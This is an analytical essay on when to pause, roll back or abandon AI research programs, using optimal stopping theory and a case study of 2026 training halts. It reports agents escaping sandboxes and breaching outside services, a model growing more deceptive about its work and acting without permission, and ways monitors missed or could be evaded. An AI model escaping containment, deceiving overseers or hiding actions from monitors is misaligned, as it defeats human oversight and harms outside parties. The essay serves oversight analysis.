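# When to halt an AI research program: optimal stopping and real options

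## The choice between continuing, pausing and rolling back

Optimal stopping is the branch of probability theory that deals with when to act while evidence keeps arriving and waiting has drawbacks. Whenever new results come in, a doctor running a drug trial must choose whether to end it or treat more patients and learn more. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out much of the early theory during the Second World War, for inspectors who had to accept or reject batches of munitions after as few tests as possible. Real options theory, named by the economist Stewart Myers, applies similar mathematics to investment. An owner who can open a factory, delay it or abandon it has the right but not the obligation to invest, like the holder of a financial option, and the theory can be used to calculate the value of that right.

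Managers at AI companies now face this kind of decision repeatedly. AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces the next AI systems, and some of that work may contain unnoticed errors. A halt gives people time to look for them, but it also leaves expensive computers idle, delays whatever good the research would do, and may let a competitor catch up.

### How much of AI research AI systems do

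In an automated research program, AI agents do most of the work, while people set the goals and review some of the results. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and correcting it. In *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues already described AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies.

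Much of the public evidence since then comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and rates its own work on a scale devised by the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI does large portions of a task under close direction) or higher, and none had reached AL5. These percentages deserve some caution. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's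 work carries a risk.

Anthropic also reported, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that the daily volume of code per engineer from July through September was more than 45 times the 2024 average (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that people remain in control and use the models largely as research assistants. Outsiders cannot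 check the whole argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Five days after METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this determination on the models it expects to build, not on those it has.

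People cannot check everything such a program produces. In August 2026, by Anthropic's account, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor examined each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. A separate system later checked the records and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those a week reached a person. Business Today reports that the system flagged one to two transcripts per thousand, which implies that it checked roughly 50 to 100 million a week and that at most one in a million reached a person this way.

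Engineers read code as part of their work, but there is now too much for them to keep up with. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's pace. The article cites Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process gains only as much as the slower parts allow. Hiring does not obviously help, since the 45-fold increase is per engineer, and each would have to read 45 times as much code as in 2024 for people to review the same share. Agents hand hours of work to other agents, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so a reviewer may see only the last of many steps. Anthropic also uses Claude to review code and automate safety audits, so a flaw in the model could affect both the work and the check on it.

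### The courses open to a manager

A hidden error is an unnoticed flaw, in the work or in the AI doing it, that later work builds on. Suppose an agent writes a faulty test that makes a poor training method look good. Other agents adopt the method, and after a month hundreds of results depend on it. The flaw may also be in the model itself. For example, a model that tends to pass tests without doing the task may help write the tests for its successor.

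A manager who suspects such an error can let the work continue as before for another period. She can pause it for a time, keeping what exists while reviewers examine it. Anthropic made a related choice in late 2026, when it put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The manager can also roll back the project to a checkpoint (a saved earlier state of a model or a codebase) and discard the work done since. Or she can abandon the program, with no intention to resume.

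A pause loses time, while a rollback also loses the work done since the checkpoint. A rollback removes the error only if the checkpoint predates it, which is hard to establish when nobody knows when the error arose. A pause that never ends has the same effect as abandonment, whatever the manager intended.

### Stopping now or deciding again later

A stopping rule specifies in advance, for every state the evidence might reach, whether to stop or continue, using only the evidence available at that point. "Halt just before the error starts to spread" is not a stopping rule, because nobody can recognise that moment when it comes. One reason to set the rule beforehand is practical. A manager who decides where to draw the line only when she reaches it will feel the most pressure to move it when a halt would be expensive.

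In the simplest models, the evidence affects the decision only through the belief p, the probability the manager currently assigns to a serious hidden error. A strange test result raises p and a clean review lowers it.

The value function, V(p), is the expected worth of standing at belief p for a manager who chooses as well as possible from then on. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed the standard way of finding it in the 1950s, and the equation bears his name:

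V(p) = max { S(p), R(p) + E[V(p′)] }

Here S(p) is what the manager expects to get if she stops now. R(p) is the immediate gain or cost of taking one more step, and p′ is the belief she will hold after that step. She does not yet know p′, so E[V(p′)] averages over the values it might take, each weighted by its probability. The value of her position, V(p), is the larger of what she expects from stopping now and what she expects from taking one more step and then facing the same choice again. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, one usually solves it backwards, starting from the last decision.

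In this equation, "stopping" means ending deliberation and choosing a final course, which may well be to let the work go ahead.

### A worked example

Suppose a month of work by an automated research program is worth +10 if it is sound and −60 if it rests on a hidden error. The manager can let the program continue, abandon it for a value of 0, or pause it for a month while reviewers examine the existing work. Pausing has a cost of delay, c, of 2. Review power, d, is the chance that a review finds a serious error if there is one. For now, d = 100% and reviewers never condemn sound work. The numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units, and later sections return to them.

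Continuing brings 10 with probability 1 − p and −60 with probability p, which makes 10(1 − p) − 60p, or 10 − 70p.

The manager can find the value of pausing by working backwards from a perfect review, after which she knows the truth. If the work is sound, she lets it run and gets 10. If it contains an error, she abandons it and gets 0. Before the review she therefore expects 10(1 − p), and subtracting 2 for the month leaves 8 − 10p. In Bellman's equation, continuing and abandoning are the two ways of stopping now, and pausing is the further step after which she decides again.

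| Belief p | Continue | Pause | Abandon | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.3 | 7.9 | 0 | Continue |
| 10% | 3 | 7 | 0 | Pause |
| 50% | −25 | 3 | 0 | Pause |
| 90% | −53 | −1 | 0 | Abandon |

Pausing loses 2 for certain. Compared with continuing, it saves 60 with probability p, so it is better when 60p exceeds 2, which means p is above 3.3%. Compared with abandoning, it preserves 10 with probability 1 − p, so it is better when 10(1 − p) exceeds 2, which means p is below 80%. The stopping rule is therefore to continue when p is below 3.3%, pause when it is between 3.3% and 80%, and abandon when it is above 80%.

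Pausing is the best choice over a wide range of probabilities. A manager who thinks it 70% likely that the work is corrupt should still pause to check, because a 30% chance of recovering 10 is worth 3 and the check costs 2. A 5% suspicion is also enough to justify a pause. If she could not pause, she would continue as long as 10 − 70p was positive, which is up to p = 14.3%, and abandon the work beyond that. At p = 10% she would continue, with an expected value of 3, compared with 7 if she could pause.

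### Changing one assumption at a time

Perfect review is the least realistic assumption in the example. If the review has power d, it misses an error with probability 1 − d, and the manager lets the flawed work run. The pause is then worth 8 − 10p − 60p(1 − d). At d = 25% this is 8 − 55p, and pausing is the best choice only when p is between 13.3% and 14.5%. At p = 10%, the manager now does better to continue, which is still worth 3, than to pause, which is worth 2.5. A month's pause in which the reviewers found nothing would lower her probability of a flaw only from 10% to 7.7%.

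When d is below 23.3%, a pause is not worthwhile at any belief p. The manager continues if p is below 14.3% and abandons the program if it is above. Weak review therefore leads managers with moderate suspicions to run risks that they would have paused to investigate if review were better, and leads those with stronger suspicions to abandon programs that a good review would quite often have cleared.

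Now suppose the manager can order as many reviews as she likes, each at a cost of 2 and each with an independent chance d = 50% of finding the error if there is one. With a single review, pausing is the best choice when the probability of an error is between 6.7% and 20%. With repeated reviews, the upper limit rises to 26.7%. If she starts at 26% and each review finds nothing, the probability falls to about 15%, then 8%, then 4%, and at 4% she resumes the work. A single review would not be worth ordering at 26%, so the value of pausing must include the value of being able to pause again, which is why V appears on both sides of Bellman's equation. The result depends on the reviews being independent. Reviewers who read the same code in the same way will tend to miss the same errors, which makes the second review worth much less than the first.

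Suppose the review is again perfect, but a manager who continues can roll back later and recover half the loss. An error then causes a loss of 30 instead of 60. Continuing is worth 10 − 40p, and pausing is better only when p exceeds 6.7%, rather than 3.3%. At p = 5%, pausing is worth 7.5, while continuing is worth 6.5 without rollback and 8 with it, so the option to roll back makes continuing the better choice.

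That calculation assumes that someone eventually notices the error. If nobody does, there is no rollback and the loss is still 60. If people notice half of all such errors, the expected loss is 45, the threshold drops to 4.4%, and pausing is again the better choice at p = 5%. Justifying a decision to continue on the grounds that rollback is possible therefore requires evidence of how often errors are noticed, which good checkpoint storage does not provide.

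A higher cost of delay narrows the pause region from both ends. If a month's pause costs 6, pausing is the best choice only when p is between 10% and 40%.

| Assumption changed | Continue below | Pause pays | Abandon above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 3.3% to 80% | 80% |
| Review power 25% | 13.3% | 13.3% to 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Review power under 23.3% | 14.3% | Never | 14.3% |
| Rollback recovers half, error always noticed | 6.7% | 6.7% to 80% | 80% |
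| Pause costs 6 | 10% | 10% to 40% | 40% |

Faster research does not necessarily strengthen the case against pausing, even though a month's halt gives up more progress. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now makes nearly as much progress in one month as it previously made in two. But the thresholds depend only on the ratios between the gain from sound work, the damage from an error and the loss from delay, so they stay the same if the speedup doubles all three.

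Speed does more harm through its effect on review power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model to estimate that AI may be multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers roughly tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Employees polled informally by METR put their own gain at about twelvefold. At a tenfold gain, reviewers working at the old speed would face what used to be ten months of output for each month the program had run, and d would fall. Reviewers can use AI too, and probably must, but then d depends on the honesty and competence of the same kind of system whose work is under suspicion. The example seems to me most sensitive to the assumption about whether AI raises review power faster than it raises the amount to review, and nobody outside the companies has published a measurement of this.

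### What information and open choices are worth

The value of information is how much seeing some evidence before deciding improves the expected outcome. At p = 10%, a manager with no review to consult would continue, for an expected payoff of 3. If she could learn for free whether the work is sound, her expected payoff would be 9, because she would collect 10 in the nine cases out of ten where it is sound and avoid the loss in the tenth. The information is therefore worth 6 to her. Pausing for the review reduces her payoff by 2, so she can expect 7 from pausing, which is 4 more than from continuing.

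Information has value only if it might change a decision. In the example, its value is 60p for p up to 14.3% and 10(1 − p) above that. It is therefore small when the manager is nearly certain either way, and it peaks at about 8.6, where continuing and abandoning look equally good. This explains the limit on weak reviews, since a review of power d is worth at most 8.6d, which is less than the 2 that the pause costs when d is below 23.3%.

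Option value is the extra value an action has because it keeps later choices open. Suppose the manager at p = 10% had to promise, before the pause began, to resume the work whatever the reviewers found. The pause would then be worth 1, which is the 3 from continuing minus the 2 lost by pausing. If she can choose after the review, the pause is worth 7. The difference of 6 is the option value, and it equals the value of information because the review is the only thing she is waiting for. Economists who study irreversible choices, such as releasing a technology that nobody can withdraw, start from the same comparison.

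A stored checkpoint also has option value, which depends on what else the manager can do. At p = 10%, if she cannot pause, a checkpoint that recovers half the loss raises the value of her position from 3 to 6. If she can pause, the checkpoint adds nothing, because pausing is already worth 7. At p = 5%, it raises the value from 7.5 to 8 even when she can pause. The two safeguards are partial substitutes, so a company that adds up their separate values will overstate its protection.

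## The training halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice halted training of its most advanced models and cancelled the planned release of a new one. Anthropic paused part of its training that summer. Their managers faced the choice in the worked example, except that they had many programs running at once and could halt some while continuing others.

### OpenAI's summer pause

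OpenAI began with a small pause. According to its post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), employees trying out a model built for long tasks ran into failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The pause also gave the company better tests for later models.

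A much larger problem came the same month, when OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest account of the response. OpenAI first paused inference (the running of a trained model) in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

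OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a scoring system rewards the results, and the model learns to repeat what scored well. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that the pause was narrower than the word "pause" implies.

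In the meantime, on 7 August, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, and the company voluntarily informed the White House. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME that the pause was not about a single incident. According to eWeek, he said that the most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour their developers did not intend, while advancing faster than the company expected.

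OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer than the two weeks. A fault in that run could have spread to more of the later work than a fault in a small one, and the company said it was using the smaller runs to check model behaviour and test its safeguards before proceeding. In the worked example, all work stops while reviewers examine what is finished. But some faults may appear only while a model is acting or training, so a complete halt would have cut off part of the evidence OpenAI was waiting for. The company also moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new, more secure environments first, so the work most likely to reveal an error restarted early.

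OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but it gave no figure. Without one, outsiders cannot work out how large a risk the company thought it was avoiding.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company ended the hold on its largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI's posts described the large run as "planned" on 18 August and as restarted on 1 September, so it is unclear whether training had already begun when the hold started. OpenAI itself decided that the requirements had been met, and neither post names an outside body that had to agree or mentions any discarded work.

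The evidence OpenAI published around the restart included honeypot tests, in which testers plant a forbidden target and see whether the model goes after it. The company based them on the evaluation from the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after the target in 56% of the tests, with its production safeguards switched off, while Astra never did. This is good evidence about Astra in those conditions, but the runs OpenAI had held back longest were meant for future versions of Astra, and a month later the company found one successor behaved worse than the original.

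### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached a live chatbot service on the internet, although OpenAI had designed the environment to have no live connection. OpenAI stopped that run. Five days later it announced that it was pausing all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported that the pause covered only internal research and development, so ChatGPT and OpenAI's API for outside developers kept running (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026).

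Accounts of what triggered the pause differ. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, Associated Press, 2026) connected it with several incidents that summer in which agents searching government websites went beyond their instructions. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents hours earlier. Its incident report attributes the decision to the events of 20 September. That report is better evidence of the formal reason, but managers had just disclosed the summer incidents and probably had those in mind too.

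*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, an article on India.com, quotes the report's explanation that OpenAI's safety case for the training relied on two assumptions. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. This one assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring detected this incident, but *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an article from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that the monitoring system had rated some of them less severely than it should have.

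A safety case sets out the assumptions that must hold for the work to be safe. These assumptions can serve as a stopping rule, because the company commits to them before anything goes wrong and managers can then recognise when one no longer holds. The September pause largely followed this pattern, although the halt took five days to spread from one run to the rest.

OpenAI's condition for restarting had two parts: it would confirm that it had closed the gap, and it would carry out additional red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Both parts concern work to be done and neither sets a level of remaining risk. A search that turned up many faults would satisfy the second part as well as one that turned up none, provided that OpenAI repaired what it found, even though a long list of faults is a reason to expect more. (Software engineers have methods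 for estimating how many remain, which a later section covers.)

OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. In some cases the agents succeeded by using previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired before resuming RL training and internal inference on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This wording does not rule out routes that take more effort.

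The 11 days in that headline are counted from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. If the wider pause began when the company announced it, most of the affected work was paused for only about six days. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

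After this halt, OpenAI also decided never to resume the run in which the incident had occurred, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. It planned to start a new run with more alignment measures and more testing. A penalty makes a behaviour less likely but does not guarantee that the tendency is gone, and further training of the same model builds on whatever remains. To be certain of not carrying the tendency over from that run, OpenAI gave up the computing already spent on it, an amount it does not appear to have disclosed.

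### The model that OpenAI did not release

Days after the pause began, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the newspaper at length. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had got worse in two respects: it was more deceptive with users about what it had and had not done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models covered by the September pause.

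OpenAI's tests had already revealed the fault, so p was close to 100% and a review would have added little. In the worked example, abandoning the work is better than pausing to review it when p is that high. But OpenAI did not have to give up everything. It hopes to roll back to a checkpoint, the base model from before reinforcement learning, and train it again for later GPT-6 models.

A company with a usable checkpoint, such as a good base model, should scrap a suspect version on weaker evidence than a company without one. Suppose the manager in the worked example can fall back on a base model worth 5, so that abandoning the work brings 5 instead of 0. A pause with a perfect review brings 10 if the work is sound and 5 if it is not, minus 2 for the delay. If p is the probability that the work is unsound, the expected value of pausing is 8 − 5p. Pausing is then better than abandoning only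 when p is below 60%, compared with 80% without the base model.

OpenAI also had little to lose by delaying. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and Mowshowitz argued that the company could skip an edition without serious harm. Altman said the decision was in the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. If that is right, the cancellation is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had no recent model on the market, or if a fault threatened outsiders without annoying customers.

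### Anthropic's pause

In mid-August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a role reversal, because Anthropic had usually been more openly cautious than OpenAI. Yet on 31 August Anthropic announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations (tests of hacking ability run with outside partners) and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. These statements are compatible, because Anthropic paused particular environments and tests and did not halt its most capable models altogether.

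A review of old records triggered the halt. According to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had escaped a test environment and reached real systems. In each, a partner's environment had misconfigured network isolation. Two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a rate of about 0.002%, which would hardly justify stopping any single run. But the incidents shared a cause, and a setup mistake in one environment makes the same mistake more likely in others, so they were evidence about the whole class of tests. The count may also be too low, because it includes only the incidents that reviewers recognised afterwards.

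The same newspaper reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, which gives some idea of the resources the halt took. Anthropic also froze the configuration of some RL environments and paused training that was not essential. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing Axios, wrote in *OpenAI приостановила обучение наиболее эффективных ИИ-моделей* (2026) that most of the training resumed after Anthropic strengthened its monitoring and the isolation of its test environments. Anthropic seems to have judged for itself that this was enough. Its policy also ties any broader pause to the size of its lead over competitors.

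Anthropic also had to rewind the training of its Mythos model because of a serious alignment mistake, according to an earlier post by thezvi on OpenAI's August pause, which cites Anthropic's risk report. The rewind appears to have drawn far less attention than the pauses.

| Halt | Length | Condition for restarting | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL on models for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger environments and wider monitoring | None mentioned |
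| OpenAI, largest RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | None mentioned |
| OpenAI, September pause | 6 to 11 days | Gap closed and more red-teaming done | The run in which the incident occurred |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for this version | None | The version itself, but not the base model |
| Anthropic, riskier RL environments | Several weeks | Stronger monitoring and isolation | None mentioned |

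Most of these conditions are met by building a safeguard. A company can easily verify that it has built one, but the safeguard may still not work, as the September incident showed less than a month after the August restart.

### The 30-minute rule

Alongside these one-off decisions, OpenAI introduced a standing rule for halting individual activities. Automated detectors inspect a frontier model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively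 within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

This is a stopping rule with a deadline, at which continuing requires proof, while halting requires only that the doubt remain.

Such a default makes sense when a mistaken halt does little harm compared with the damage it might prevent. Suppose that an interruption causes a loss of 1 and an unauthorised act a loss of 50, and that halting prevents the act. If p is now the probability that the alert is real, letting the activity run has an expected loss of 50p. Halting has a loss of 1, so it is the better choice whenever p is above 2%. The teams should therefore halt even if they think there is a 95% chance that nothing is wrong.

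With a threshold this low, a check must be very reliable to clear an alert. Suppose that one in five alerts is real, and that staff examine the records and find nothing suspicious. If their check would catch half of all real violations, the probability that the alert is real falls from 20% to about 11%, and they should still halt. To bring it below 2%, the check must catch about 92% of real violations. OpenAI's demand for a conclusive answer fits this arithmetic, because a quick look that finds nothing wrong is only weak evidence that the alert is false.

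The company has reason to wait 30 minutes instead of halting at the first alert because staff can probably clear most false alarms in that time with little loss. Suppose staff can clear 90% of false alarms within the half hour, and a real violation does a tenth of its damage during the wait. Checking first then has a lower expected loss than halting at once as long as fewer than about 15% of alerts are real. If the violation can do all its damage within half an hour, the limit falls to about 1.8%. A faster or more capable agent does more harm in the same time, so a deadline that suits today's models may be too long for later ones.

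The incident of 20 September was an early test of this system. Mediafax reported that the monitors raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and that a person began to review it three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have cleared it or paused the run within about 45 minutes of the agent reaching the service. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

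People or the system also misread some alerts. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was treated as a sign that it had not reached the outside, although it had contacted outside services. A company that relies on such poor evidence can behave as if its threshold were much higher than the 2% it has on paper.

OpenAI has since worked to carry out halts faster. In November it said that a new control system could stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The system acts directly on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has not built its own off switch. It shortens only the last step of a halt, because someone must still decide to give the order.

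OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing being monitored, with wide variation between workloads. At that rate, monitoring a workload for ten weeks uses as much computing as running it unmonitored for two. If monitoring let a company avoid one two-week halt every ten weeks, the computing saved would roughly equal the computing used, not counting any harm prevented. The comparison is rough because computers can do other work during a pause and because monitoring reveals faults that lead to pauses.

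The value of spending on monitoring depends on whether it detects the misbehaviour that matters. The monitoring relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cited OpenAI's earlier finding that this technique does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. Monitoring could therefore become less effective without anyone noticing, because a drop in alerts could be mistaken for better behaviour.

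### Safety cases as a condition for continuing

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines that would extend the demand for proof from single alerts to whole training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that AI is harder to treat so rigorously because new and unexpected behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

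Several senior managers would review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the technology site IT之家. The reviewers would include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for a run would also be judged in their performance reviews on its safety case and on how any incident was handled.

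Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a run than to continue it. Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of objecting to a flawed run and a 5% chance of objecting to a sound one. If they judge independently, at least one will object to a flawed run 87.5% of the time and to a sound run about 14% of the time. The company stops more sound runs in exchange for catching more flawed ones. The gain would be smaller in practice because the reviewers would all read the same documents, so their judgements would not be independent.

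The guidelines also address two weaknesses that the September incident exposed or might have exposed. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically, so that stopping it doesn't depend on a tired or reluctant person. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating training data or scoring other models, so that they can remove its influence. A rollback removes that influence only where the developer knows which later work depended on the model, and choosing how far back to go is a separate problem.

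Other recommendations would protect the evidence that a decision to halt depends on. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and checks on whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that would block a run. The recommendations also include keeping a model's reasoning from automated graders, because training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

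### Who decides when to restart

In each case, the company that halted the work also decided when it was safe to resume, which critics see as a conflict of interest. The developer bears most of the losses from a delay, while much of the harm from an unauthorised act may fall on others, such as Hugging Face or the companies that Anthropic's models breached. Suppose that only 10 of the 50 units of damage in the example above fall on the developer. If it counts only its own losses, it will halt at a threshold of 10%, although the best threshold for everyone together is 2%. The same bias would lead it to restart too early. Even an honest developer could make these mistakes, because its managers see the losses from idle research every day and the damage to outsiders only occasionally.

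Outsiders also depend on the developer for most of the facts. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had hijacked a dormant website and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident. The developer can also fail to notice an error for weeks. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June, but OpenAI did not identify the incident until 11 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September.

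OpenAI has accepted part of the criticism. Its head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said in September that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine (*OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, The Indian Express). He added that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed. OpenAI published six incident reports that day and promised to publish more. Condon reported that OpenAI also said it expects to "hit pause" again as other issues emerge, which suggests that it does not regard its restarts as final.

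OpenAI also points to its own checks. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A board committee is less exposed to the daily pressure of a research schedule than the managers of a training run, but it still belongs to the organisation that a delay would set back. The post also does not make review by the advisory group compulsory in every case.

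In August, Anthropic responded by publishing its reasoning and arguing that its safeguards made a general pause unnecessary. Readers of the long public report can criticize the argument but cannot inspect the systems it describes. METR later investigated the speed of research inside the company, but it had no say in the decision to resume training.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. Training had resumed three weeks before the report.

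Outsiders can find errors that the developer missed, which raises review power, but their findings do not delay a restart. The US government does not intend to delay one either. In September, President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would help most here if it could require a company to show its evidence before training resumes, but the companies have not yet said whether it will be able to do so.

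## Detecting a fault that begins at an unknown time

A manager who relies on monitors rarely has proof that something is wrong, so she has to decide when a series of alerts, some of them false, justifies a halt. Statisticians have studied this kind of decision since the 1940s, first for munitions inspection and then for factories where a machine might go out of adjustment at any time.

### Wald's sequential test

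Wald's sequential test deals with the simpler case, in which the research program has been either sound or faulty from the beginning. Suppose an automated monitor flags 5% of days when the program is sound and 30% of days when it is faulty. After each day, an inspector calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of her observations so far if the program is faulty, divided by their probability if it is sound. A flag is six times as likely if the program is faulty, so it multiplies the ratio by 6. A day without a flag multiplies it by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74.

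Wald's rule is to keep watching as long as the ratio stays between two bounds. If the inspector accepts a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, the bounds are 19 (95% divided by 5%) and 1/19. Flags on the first two days would raise the ratio to 36, and she would declare a fault. Ten days without a flag would lower it to 0.047, below 1/19, and she would declare the process sound.

The test saves time because clear cases end early. An inspector who fixed the number of days in advance would need 24 days to keep both error rates under 5%. Wald's approximation gives an average of about 8 days for a faulty process and 13 for a sound one, though the true averages are somewhat higher because the ratio jumps past a bound instead of landing on it. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether the process is faulty or sound.

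But a research program that is sound today may go wrong next week, and Wald's ratio is slow to detect such a change. If the inspector kept multiplying through 100 days without a flag, the ratio would become so small that she would need 19 flags in a row to recognise a fault that began on day 101.

### Shiryaev's problem

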